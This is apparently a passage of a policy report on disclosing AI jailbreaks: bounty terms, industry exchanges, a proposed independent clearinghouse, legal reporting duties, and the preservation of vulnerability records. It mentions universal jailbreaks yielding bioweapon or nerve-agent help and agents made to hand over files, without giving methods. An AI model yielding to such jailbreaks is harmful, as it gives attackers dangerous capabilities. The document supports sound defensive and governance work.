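Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two jailbreak programmes. After the government's action over Fable 5, Anthropic needed to show that it could handle reports of cyber jailbreaks credibly. That is plausible, but the programmes may also differ because a leaked method for getting help with a biological weapon could do irreversible harm, and because a company that pays $35,000 can ask for more in return than one that pays nothing.

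They also argue that a researcher who won't sign a non-disclosure agreement has nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak. This is too strong in Anthropic's case, because its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offers a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, in addition to the email address. The page describes how to submit a jailbreak, but that is not a promise to fix it or to let the researcher publish.

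Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. But a researcher who does this with a jailbreak already submitted to Anthropic's biological bounty could break the bounty's terms.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its policy on assigning CVE identifiers and refers reporters to "dedicated channels". One of these is its biological bounty, which researchers must apply and be accepted to join. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also have exclusions for jailbreaks. None of these exclusions stops a researcher who has signed no agreement from publishing, although the developer's usage policy may forbid the testing that found the flaw.

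Strict terms can deter people from reporting flaws privately. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many people who find jailbreaks post them on X because they don't want to sign a permanent agreement. When OpenAI announced a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, most of the reaction on the forum Hacker News was critical. One commenter had the right interests for the work but thought that signing was "a lot to ask". Forum comments can't show how many good researchers stay away, but a bounty gains little secrecy if it attracts only people who would have kept quiet anyway.

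When another organisation has to fix a flaw, OpenAI and Anthropic instead accept coordinated disclosure as the norm. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in third-party software, including those it finds with AI agents. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws its models find in open-source software and in closed software it has permission to test.

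Governments encourage the same norm. In July 2026 CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published guidance on setting up disclosure programmes. Jamison (2026) reports in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* that the guidance is for software makers and online service providers, and that it calls for public policies on how to submit, test and track reports. A developer of hosted models is an online service provider, but such guidance doesn't oblige it to treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities.

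### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over most of this work. It would do four jobs:

- *Take in reports.* Outside researchers and users could submit jailbreaks all year. The clearinghouse would check who they were and hold them to a limited non-disclosure agreement.
- *Grade them.* It would use one severity rubric, written with the developers' input, and ask outside specialists to check whether an output is really dangerous.
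- *Coordinate the fix.* It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix, and help developers share defences.
- *Pay and publish.* After the embargo, it would help researchers to publish under their own names and pay a bounty from money the developers provide. It would also publish how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each model's fixes take.

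Much of this already exists at CERT/CC, and FLARE-AI can send reports there. But CERT/CC doesn't pay bounties, and no one requires developers to take part. Because developers would pay for the bounties, they could also put pressure on the clearinghouse, as members can with an exchange they fund. A multi-year contract paid in advance would reduce that pressure.

Identity checks would make it harder for a criminal to pose as a researcher and collect other people's findings, but reporters who fear a lawsuit may want to stay anonymous. A clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports and check identities only when it pays someone or shows them another person's findings.

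### One jailbreak by three routes

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from two companies, A and B. Both companies belong to the same member-funded exchange, and each can block the jailbreak within 30 days of hearing about it.

On the first route, the researcher submits the jailbreak to A's bounty program, whose terms forbid disclosure without consent. A fixes its model and tells nobody. On the second, the researcher uses A's public form, and A shares the jailbreak through the exchange on day 10. On the third, the researcher reports it to a clearinghouse that follows CERT/CC's 45-day rule but never publishes the method.

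| Route | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's bounty | The researcher and A know | Still only the researcher and A; A has a fix | No one else knows; B's model is still open to the jailbreak | No change, unless A gives consent or someone else finds it |
| Exchange | The researcher and A know | A, B and the other members know; A has a fix | B also has a fix; customers know nothing | The public might see the jailbreak counted in a yearly total, if the exchange publishes one |
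| Clearinghouse | The researcher, the clearinghouse, A, B and a government contact know | The same people know; A and B have fixes | The public knows the affected models, the severity and the state of each fix | The same record remains, and researchers can compare repair times |

The bounty does worst here because A chose not to share the jailbreak with B. Terms like Anthropic's would let A share it, so a flaw reported through a bounty can still reach an exchange. But the researcher has no right to insist that A share it, and may never learn whether A did. A hospital could therefore use B's model for a year with a weakness that A fixed in its own model in the first month.

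The exchange protects the hospital from the jailbreak by day 40 without the hospital knowing. That may be good enough when the fix is quick. But if B needed six months, the hospital wouldn't know to switch off risky features in the meantime. A developer outside the exchange would hear nothing, even if the jailbreak worked on its model too.

With the clearinghouse, the hospital learns of the problem on day 45. Both models are fixed by then, so the warning is of little use to the hospital, though it does show which company was quicker. The disclosure matters most if B misses the deadline. Under CERT/CC's usual rule, the clearinghouse would publish anyway, which would warn the hospital that B's model is unsafe but also show attackers which model to try. The clearinghouse could give B more time, but if B learned that it would always get an extension, it would have little reason to meet the deadline.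 Allowing only one extension, of fixed length, would limit this problem.

### Who hears first when AI finds the flaw

OpenAI has proposed disclosing critical flaws in widely used software through a process with no fixed period. The proposal came out of a two-month effort to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* announcement of 21 October 2026, the security firm Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find one critical flaw, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported two.

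Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They use frontier models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many users, such as software distributors and hosting companies, get a head start.
3. Governments join. For PHP the team brought in CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's Super Intelligence Force and partners abroad.
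4. Maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors, providers and operators.
5. The patch comes out, and the team helps operators to install it.

The maintainers make the final decision on who learns of a flaw before the public does. They consider how many people an organisation protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep the flaw secret. Each recipient gets only the information its job requires, which can range from signs of an attack in network logs to a working exploit. If the flaw leaks or attackers start using it, the maintainers reconsider the disclosure timetable.

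The process suits PHP better than a short, rigid deadline would, because a hosting company may need weeks to protect millions of sites. OpenAI left the hardest question open, asking maintainers and operators how long the period before disclosure should be and how to balance early warnings against the risk of a leak. Without an agreed limit, a slow vendor or a government could keep asking for more time.

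Wiz's independent discovery of the flaw is a good argument for setting a limit. An attacker could have found it too, and OpenAI expects such findings to "increase sharply".

The plan covers ordinary software flaws. Its stages would need to change for a jailbreak, because no outside maintainer controls a hosted model. If OpenAI applied the plan to a jailbreak of ChatGPT, an OpenAI employee would make the final decision.

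### Gold Eagle and the state's own interest

The US government wants a larger role in flaw disclosure. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the White House launched in July, is meant to use AI to handle reports of ordinary software flaws, not jailbreaks.

*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts interviewed in August thought the government had promised too much. They did think the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch or protect first, which is useful, though more modest than fixing the country's software. A clearinghouse can merge duplicate reports and rank the rest, but it can't write patches for overloaded volunteers unless it also pays for engineers. The number of flaws Gold Eagle has handled since July is unconfirmed.

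A government that hears of a flaw first may also want to use it, because intelligence agencies break into foreign computers through flaws that the vendor doesn't know about. The US National Security Agency reportedly used one Windows flaw for about five years. It warned Microsoft only after losing control of its hacking tools. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack used the leaked code to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

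US agencies follow a written policy, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Anthropic notes that the government says disclosure serves the national interest in the vast majority of cases. The remaining cases are the problem, because they probably include the most powerful flaws, and outsiders can't review the decisions.

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. A company will rarely have a patch by then, so officials may hold a list of flaws that can still be exploited.

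A US agency has little need for a secret jailbreak of an American model, because it can try to get a version with fewer safeguards from the developer by contract. It might have more use for a jailbreak that works on a foreign model, or one that makes a target's AI agent hand over files. A clearinghouse could tell governments and developers about a jailbreak at the same time, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, which could reduce the risk that an agency uses it before the developer can fix it. The clearinghouse could also refuse any official request to delay a fix, and publish the number of such requests.

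### Reports that the law requires

The law requires some disclosures regardless of what the developer, the exchange or the clearinghouse decides. Statutory deadlines continue to run during an embargo, and a private confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse a company from meeting them.

| Law | Reporting duty applies from | What a company must report | Deadline | Do reports become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
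| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents, in digital products | Early warning in 24 hours and details in 72; for a flaw, a final report 14 days after a fix | Not automatically; ENISA can list a fixed flaw with the manufacturer's agreement |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | No |
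| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 in the original Act | Serious incidents | At most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents at frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No; the state publishes anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |

The third row is less certain than the others. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the date when most providers will have to start reporting is unconfirmed.

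The Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of these laws that is mainly about flaws. If attackers exploited the invented memory bug in the model-serving library, the company that sells the library would have a day to warn ENISA and a national response team. It would also have to tell affected users. A volunteer who earns no money from maintaining a library would have no such duty.

It is doubtful whether the Act covers jailbreaks. It applies to products and the remote services they need to work, so a model that people use only through a website may fall outside it. For jailbreaks to be covered, a regulator would also have to accept that a model giving a forbidden answer is a security failure.

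Before the EU adopted the Act, dozens of security experts warned that it would give many government agencies early knowledge of unfixed flaws. The final text lets the national team that first receives a report delay passing it to other countries for security reasons. A delay means fewer officials know about the flaw in the first days, but they may still include people with links to an intelligence service.

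The reporting rules in the AI Act and SB 53 cover incidents. Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves harm such as a death, major damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A jailbreak that a researcher finds and nobody misuses meets neither definition.

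In the example of companies A and B, none of these laws would require a report on any of the four dates. If a criminal used the jailbreak on B's model to kill someone, B might have to report the death within days. A might not have to report anything, even though it had known about the jailbreak all along. Officials can learn about some of the worst consequences of a secret flaw through these laws, but they won't learn about the flaw in time to prevent the harm.

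### Should some jailbreaks stay secret for ever?

Some jailbreak methods should stay secret indefinitely, such as one that gets usable instructions for a nerve agent from a model whose weights anyone can download. The usual argument for publication is that users can protect themselves once they know about a flaw, but knowing about this one wouldn't help them do so. The developer can't recall the downloaded copies, so no fix will ever reach them all, and a single reader could use the published method to kill many people. The same method might also work on next year's more capable models.

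Defenders of secrecy can object to publishing even a summary. OpenAI warns in its plan for software flaws that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". A redacted record may prompt attackers to look for the method, and AI tools can do much of the searching. More exact records help attackers more.

The objection that disclosure helps attackers is strong against detailed records but much weaker against bare ones. A record can give the date, the model, the broad severity and the time to repair without revealing how the jailbreak works. Attackers learn little from such a record, since they can already assume that jailbreaks exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Customers and governments gain more from the record, because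 they can see whether a developer takes three days or nine months to fix a serious problem.

A clearinghouse could avoid most of the remaining danger by choosing when to name the model. It could wait until the flaw is fixed, and until then count the jailbreak only in a total across all developers. A model with downloadable weights will never be completely fixed, so the clearinghouse could name it after a fixed period to let users such as hospitals stop using it. Someone other than the developer should decide on any further delay, because a company could cite security to avoid embarrassment.

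Barton-Cooper and Gleave would rewrite the non-disclosure agreements along similar lines. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could tell governments and other affected developers straight away. They could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed. The time limit matters most to researchers whose reports are ignored, because without it a developer could enforce silence by never fixing the model.

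## What happens to the records when owners or funders change

A published record may no longer be readable ten years later. The owner can close the database, sell it, put it behind a paywall or quietly rewrite its records. Even if a record stays unchanged, the web pages it cites can disappear. All of this has happened to well-known collections of software flaws, and one recent case involves a platform for flaws in AI software.

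### A charity's database goes private

HD Moore, who created the hacking toolkit Metasploit, announced the Open Source Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) in August 2002. In an interview for Network World's *Open-source vulnerabilities database shuts down*, Moore said the founders were worried about Bugtraq, a collection of flaws that Symantec had acquired by buying SecurityFocus. They wanted a database that no large company controlled.

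Volunteers set up a charity, the Open Security Foundation, in 2004 to secure OSVDB's future, but it never had enough money or help. *OSVDB, FIN, and Lessons Learned* (jericho, 2020) reports that Brian Martin, who blogs as jericho, and one other volunteer did more than 95% of the work of entering flaws for about five years. Security companies copied the entries into their own products, and one that was clearly making good money from them offered $20. Around the end of 2007 the project changed "Open Source" in its name to "Open Sourced" and began to require a paid licence for commercial use, but for the next four years no company wanted to buy one.

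In 2011 the company Risk Based Security began paying staff to maintain OSVDB. Moore says the company held an exclusive licence to the content and that Jake Kouns, who ran OSVDB, had started the company. The funding helped at first, and by November 2013 OSVDB listed more than 100,000 flaws, over 20,000 more than CVE. But bulk downloads began to require a login and later stopped. In May 2015 the public site stopped receiving new entries, and nobody complained for months.

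OSVDB closed on 5 April 2016. Softpedia (2016) reported that the database went offline at once and that every link led to the project's blog, although Moore says the redirection had begun in February. Risk Based Security kept the data and sold it as VulnDB, which now belongs to Flashpoint. The public got no final copy, and Moore pointed out that nobody could legally host a mirror. Dozens of security products still cited OSVDB numbers, and many flaws had no other identifier.

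Moore and Martin disagree about the cause. Moore thinks the managers grew disillusioned with the community and began treating the data as theirs. Martin says they restricted access only after years without help, and that outsiders had contributed a tiny fraction of the entries. Martin has a point about money, because customers asked Risk Based Security why they should pay for a feed they could copy from OSVDB for free. An open licence would have saved the records in 2016 but made them harder to sell in the years before. Other databases also restricted access. By Martin's account, the security company Secunia had moved most of its information behind a login a couple of years earlier.

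### Bugtraq's owners and 120,000 dead links

Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, outlived the database that was meant to replace it. When Symantec bought the list's host, SecurityFocus, in 2002, SecurityFocus told subscribers that both companies wanted to "ease any fears" about a change in the list's character. The list ran for about 17 years under Symantec, but the assurance did not bind later owners. Broadcom acquired Symantec in November 2019 and sold part of it, including SecurityFocus, to Accenture in April 2020.

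Posts to Bugtraq had stopped by then, but accounts differ on when. *Saving Bugtraq* (jericho, 2021) dates the last post to 26 July 2019, while the security researcher Jonathan Brossard dates the shutdown to 4 February 2020. The owners announced nothing until 15 January 2021, when a farewell message went out to the list (Bugtraq, 2021).

Two days later, Accenture Security reversed its decision and promised in *On Second Thought* (2021) to keep Bugtraq running, citing feedback from inside and outside the firm. According to jericho, an insider had been lobbying managers since May 2020 and had just given up when an article on the news site ZDNet caught the attention of some executives. The list survived because of one persistent employee and one journalist, and a registry cannot rely on that kind of help.

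The rescue didn't last either. The securityfocus.com domain lapsed and went on sale for $175,000, according to *Restore SecurityFocus & Bugtraq*, Brossard's appeal for money to buy it. More than 120,000 links to the domain in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) no longer worked. A buyer could have put anything at those addresses, including fake patches that infected the computers of defenders who followed the links. At one point the appeal had raised $218. Brossard obtained the domain anyway, and Bugtraq (2026) relaunched there on 7 August. The number of old links that work again is unconfirmed.

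The list's archives survived because outsiders, including the independent site seclists.org and the Internet Archive, had copied them. The people who relaunched the list also thank Solar Designer, a well-known security developer, for preserving them. Even so, a scanner or a hurried analyst who followed a link from a CVE record found nothing.

Links matter because a CVE record is short and relies on other pages for its evidence. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Prediction* counted 251,485 references in a large sample of NVD entries.

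The 2022 paper found that the median entry had two references and many had only one. The 50 most-cited websites accounted for 86% of all references in 2016 and 74% in 2021, so the loss of a single popular site can damage thousands of records. A willing owner can prevent this with little effort. When the security archive Packet Storm rebuilt its site under a new domain, it left the archive untouched and redirected the old links.

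### Backdated records in China

Records can also change while the database stays open. In November 2017 the security company Recorded Future reported that China's national database, CNNVD, usually published flaws faster than the NVD, taking 13 days on average compared with 33. But it was unusually slow to publish some dangerous ones. Recorded Future concluded that the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service behind CNNVD, was holding these back while it considered using them.

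Recorded Future had identified 268 flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had published within six days and its Chinese counterpart, CNNVD, had taken more than 26 days to publish. *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports that when the company checked them again in February 2018, CNNVD had changed the publication dates of 267, making them 57 days earlier on average. For example, it had changed the date for CVE-2017-0199 from 7 June to 13 April 2017, one day after the NVD's date.

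A routine clean-up of dates doesn't fit the evidence well. Recorded Future checked some of the flaws that CNNVD had published at normal speed and found no changes, but it found new dates on 72 of 75 slow entries that its first report hadn't covered. The ministry's motive is still an inference.

Backdating can hurt people who relied on the original record. Suppose attackers used CVE-2017-0199 on 15 May 2017 against a company that followed only CNNVD. The company had no warning until June, but the altered entry makes it look as if the company ignored a warning for a month. Recorded Future could prove the change only because it had kept screenshots and its own list of dates. An AI developer that kept the only record of its own jailbreaks would be tempted to make a similar edit, since changing the date of a report to six months later would make a slow fix look quick.

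### huntr under its third owner

Adam Nygate founded huntr in 2020 to pay researchers for flaws in open-source software. By 2022 it was the world's fifth-largest CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), according to DEVOPSdigest's *Protect AI Acquires huntr and Launches Bug Bounty Platform* (2023). The start-up Protect AI bought it in August 2023 and restricted it to AI and machine learning. Huntr passed to the security company Palo Alto Networks in July 2025.

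In June 2026 huntr became a contest, and its *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* invited people to attack sample AI agents, such as a medical triage bot, for cash prizes. The platform stopped accepting reports on open-source software on 30 June and froze the old programme on 31 July. Huntr said that it would keep any unprocessed reports "strictly private" and pay no bounties for them. Researchers and maintainers could read their past reports until 30 August. Huntr advised them to export anything they wanted to keep, because it could not guarantee access after the end of October. It is unconfirmed whether the old reports are still available.

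There were good reasons to stop taking new reports. The Apache Software Foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* says that the number of reports from huntr had risen sharply while their quality "imploded", apparently because people were writing them with language models. Apache, which maintains hundreds of open-source projects, stopped accepting reports from huntr. But receiving too many new reports is no reason to withdraw old ones, which cost little to store.

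The flaws that huntr had already numbered still have records on the CVE List, where a new owner can't delete them. But many of those records cite a report on huntr's website as evidence, so the SecurityFocus problem could recur for AI software. Users may never learn of flaws that were still in the queue unless the researchers report them elsewhere.

In one version of its FAQ, Huntr promises "ample notice" before any change to its remaining programme, which covers flaws in model files, and says it will process all pending reports. Another version contains neither promise, and it is unclear which came first. This uncertainty is a good argument for keeping a public history of a database's terms as well as its records.

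### Safeguards, and how they fail

An irrevocable open licence is the easiest safeguard to adopt. MITRE's terms give everyone a perpetual licence to copy and redistribute the CVE List, so a company that took over the list could not make existing copies illegal. But a licence helps only if someone has made a copy, and it doesn't cover future entries. OSVDB's managers, for example, were free to put later work under stricter terms.

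The CVE Program publishes its list on GitHub, where anyone can mirror it by downloading the records and all their earlier versions. Microsoft owns GitHub and has thousands of flaws on the list, so it would be unwise to rely on the GitHub copy alone. Someone who controls the original can also rewrite its history, and only a person with an independent copy would notice.

A mirror also can't assign numbers to new flaws. During the 2025 contract scare, Matt Tait, an executive at the security company Corellium, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that a list without new entries would "rapidly fall out of date and stop being useful". That is true for a company deciding what to patch this week, but a frozen copy would still be valuable to a historian or a court.

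When a CNA withdraws a CVE record, it marks the record "rejected" and the number stays on the list. Readers can therefore still look up a number cited in an old advisory, and nobody can assign it to another flaw. However, the rejection notice replaces the original description, so a vendor that wrongly rejects a real flaw hides it from most readers, who won't think to search the version history.

A tamper-evident log makes changes like CNNVD's visible. The operator puts each day's records through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character does. Each fingerprint also covers the previous day's, so editing an old record changes that day's fingerprint and every later one. An outsider who saved any of those fingerprints before the edit can detect it. If CNNVD had kept such a log, it could not have backdated the publication of CVE-2017-0199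 to April, because no fingerprint before June would have covered the entry. Web browsers already use similar logs to detect improperly issued security certificates.

The same technique works for secret records. An exchange could publish the fingerprint of each jailbreak report, with random text added so that nobody could confirm a guess about its contents. Years later it could reveal the report and prove that the text had not changed since filing. But a log can't show that a report was true, or restore one that the exchange has destroyed.

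Escrow can protect the records from destruction. The operator regularly deposits a copy with an outside party, which releases it if a stated event occurs. Deposits tend to become outdated unless someone checks them, and a new owner may deny that the event has happened. A contract that releases the data if the database "closes" would have been little use to OSVDB's readers, who lost the bulk downloads first, then the updates and finally the website. A better trigger is one that any outsider can check, such as the full public download being unavailable for 90 days.

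Someone also has to pay for the handover and take over the work. A reserve fund covers staff and servers for a limited time, if the managers haven't already spent it keeping the database running. A named successor can refuse the job, or accept it and then sell the records. The duty to keep the records open therefore has to pass to each new owner along with them. The assurances given to Bugtraq's subscribers in 2002 included no such requirement.

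### How Crossref binds itself

Academic publishing has faced the same problem and has done more to solve it. Many services depend on the databases that store the permanent identifiers of scholarly articles. Bilder, Lin and Neylon (2015) warned in *Principles for Open Scholarly Infrastructures* that private owners could restrict access to these databases and undo the benefits of open research, and they proposed rules to prevent this.

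The current version of the Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure, POSI (2025), covers governance, money and what it calls insurance. Several of its rules bear directly on the failures above:

- An organisation should have a "living will" that explains how it would hand over or wind down its services, with criteria for an acceptable successor.
- It should earn its income from services and not from selling the data.
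- Grants and other temporary money should pay only for temporary work.
- It should keep a financial reserve large enough for an orderly closure or transfer.
- It should make its data and software openly available, and deposit copies with at least one trusted outside archive.

These rules would have allowed OSVDB to charge companies for fast, reliable access or for technical support, but not for the right to use the entries.

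Crossref, which registers identifiers for journal articles and other research, shows that a member-funded body can follow most of these principles. Its board adopted them in 2020. Its members register about 37,000 records a day, and anyone may read the data for free. Crossref says about a third of its income comes from annual dues and two thirds from services, on a budget of around $12 million. In 2023 it reached its goal of a reserve equal to 12 months of operating costs. Its finances look healthy. In July 2026 the board decided to lower some fees because Crossref kept taking in more than it needed.

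Crossref publicly assesses how well it meets each principle. Crossref's *2024 POSI audit* reports that it had not fully met two of them. Some of its software was still not open source, and a board of 16 could not properly represent more than 21,000 members in 160 countries, let alone the non-members who use the data. Crossref's *Operations & sustainability* says the principles are valuable because they turn good intentions into "checkable commitments". A future board could vote to abandon the principles, but everyone would be able to see which commitment it had broken, and people would keep the data they had already copied.

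Crossref is an imperfect comparison because publishers pay it to make their articles easier to find, while an AI developer would be paying for a permanent record of its own failures. Few of Crossref's thousands of members could threaten it by leaving, whereas the Frontier Model Forum has only six members. Crossref shows that members can fund a permanent public record, but not that AI companies would agree to do so. They would probably have to accept the arrangement as a condition of joining, before anyone knew whose flaws the database would contain.

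### Charities and trade associations

The legal form of the organisation behind a database affects who gets the assets if that organisation dissolves. In the United States, most charities fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Under the *Charity* guidance from the IRS, the US tax agency, a charity must permanently dedicate its assets to an exempt purpose, such as education or science. If it dissolves, they must go to another exempt purpose or to a government for public use. The IRS once ruled that a group did not qualify, partly because its articles would have given its assets to its members.

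Trade associations fall under section 501(c)(6). The IRS requires them to promote a common business interest and does not allow their net earnings to benefit any member. Federal tax law does not require them to dedicate their assets to the public, so members can receive whatever assets remain after a dissolution if state law and the association's rules allow it.

| Organisation | What it holds | Legal form | Must its assets stay in public-benefit use after dissolution? |
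|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | AVID | US non-profit; tax class unconfirmed | Yes, if it is a 501(c)(3) charity |
| MITRE | Copyright and trademark of CVE | 501(c)(3) charity | Yes |
| CVE Foundation | No part of the CVE List so far | Non-profit; tax class unconfirmed | Yes, if it is a 501(c)(3) charity |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members' exchange | 501(c)(6) trade association | Federal tax law does not require it |

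AVID, which calls itself a grassroots effort without "deep pockets", says its parent gained recognition as a US non-profit in April 2023. Computer Weekly's *CVE Foundation pledges continuity after Mitre funding cut* reported that the CVE Foundation wants to maintain the "integrity and availability" of the existing CVE database. The foundation doesn't own that database, so it can't decide what happens to it.

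Charity law controls where a charity's assets go when it dissolves, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the records online. A database could pass to another charity that had no interest in running it. A charity can also license its data to a company while it is still operating, which is how OSVDB's entries ended up in a commercial product. The POSI FAQ similarly notes that being a non-profit doesn't automatically mean following the POSI principles.

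The Forum's structure gives it even fewer obligations. It has one class of voting members, according to Siviq, a website that republishes non-profits' tax data. An early filing shows net assets of $974,676 and yearly expenses of $1,026,420, enough to cover about 11 months of spending. That looks close to Crossref's reserve, but Siviq also lists $500,000 in payments the Forum had not yet received, about half of its total assets. If those were membership fees, part of the reserve depended on the same companies whose departure it might have to cover.

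### When a member leaves an exchange

Suppose one of the Forum's six members leaves after sharing 40 jailbreaks and receiving 200. It may want the others to delete its 40, some of which still work on its models, and they may want it to delete their 200. The Forum's agreement is unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether either side would have to delete anything, how long the duty of confidentiality lasts, or whether a former member would still be allowed to warn its customers about what it learned.

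Ordinary confidentiality contracts often require the recipient to return or destroy the information, which works badly for shared vulnerability records. A company that has trained its model to resist a rival's jailbreak can delete the file, but it can't easily undo the training, and undoing it wouldn't make anyone safer. Deletion could also destroy evidence. If the jailbreak later contributed to a death, a court might want to know which companies knew about it and when.

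A dissolution would be worse, because each company might keep a partial set of reports under a contract with an organisation that no longer existed, and perhaps none of them would have the right to publish any. The Forum has not published its terms for dissolution either, and it is unconfirmed whether the proposed SAFE exchange has any. FLARE-AI avoids this problem by keeping no copies of the reports it forwards, but their survival then depends on the recipients.

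A sensible agreement would require that a redacted version of each record go to a public registry if the organization running the database dissolved. The prompts could go to an independent body, such as the CERT Coordination Center, which would keep them secret and review them every few years. A member that left would lose access to new reports but could not withdraw its old ones. Companies might share a little less because they could never take a report back, but they would know the terms before sharing anything.

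### When the model no longer exists

The discussion so far depends on people still being able to check a record whose evidence is intact. With ordinary software, they usually can. Anyone who finds the record of the invented memory bug in 2036 can download version 2.1 of the library, send it the malformed request and watch it crash. But the public cannot download old versions of a hosted model, so once the developer changes or retires it, nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

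A model's response to a jailbreak can change greatly within months. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tried a well-known jailbreak on two versions of GPT-4. It obtained an answer 78% of the time from the March version and 31% of the time from the June version. A sceptic who tested the June version could easily have concluded that the March finding was exaggerated.

Developers could keep the old models. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. That makes later tests possible in principle, but outsiders have no right to demand them. A jailbreak also has to defeat the filters around the model and the hidden instructions it receives, and a company can change these many times while the weights stay the same.

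A record of a jailbreak therefore has to preserve the test itself:

- the exact name of the model, the product through which the researcher reached it, and the dates;
- the settings, tools and any known system instructions;
- the full prompts and answers, under seal if they are dangerous;
- the number of attempts and successes, and the rule for counting a success;
- the name of anyone independent who repeated the test, and when.

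The number of attempts matters because models answer partly at random. If a jailbreak works 20% of the time, a person who tries it five times has a 33% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A later reader therefore learns very little from a record that contains only "reproduced" or "could not reproduce".

The AI Incident Database offers a partial model for preserving evidence. It groups press reports about the same event under one incident number and stores their text, so an entry can survive the closure of a newspaper's website. It also links to copies in the Internet Archive and publishes regular snapshots of the whole database. If a researcher cites the snapshot used for a count, a critic can download it and repeat the count. But the publishers still own the articles, so the database can't put them under an open licence.

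These methods preserve reports of an incident but not the model's behaviour, which journalists have rarely tested under controlled conditions. For a jailbreak, the equivalent of Recorded Future's screenshots would be a test by an independent organisation before the developer applies its fix. A coordinator could arrange this test during the embargo, when the flaw still exists and the developer already knows about it. If the fix can't wait, the developer could keep a frozen copy of the whole system, including the filters, and let the coordinator test that.
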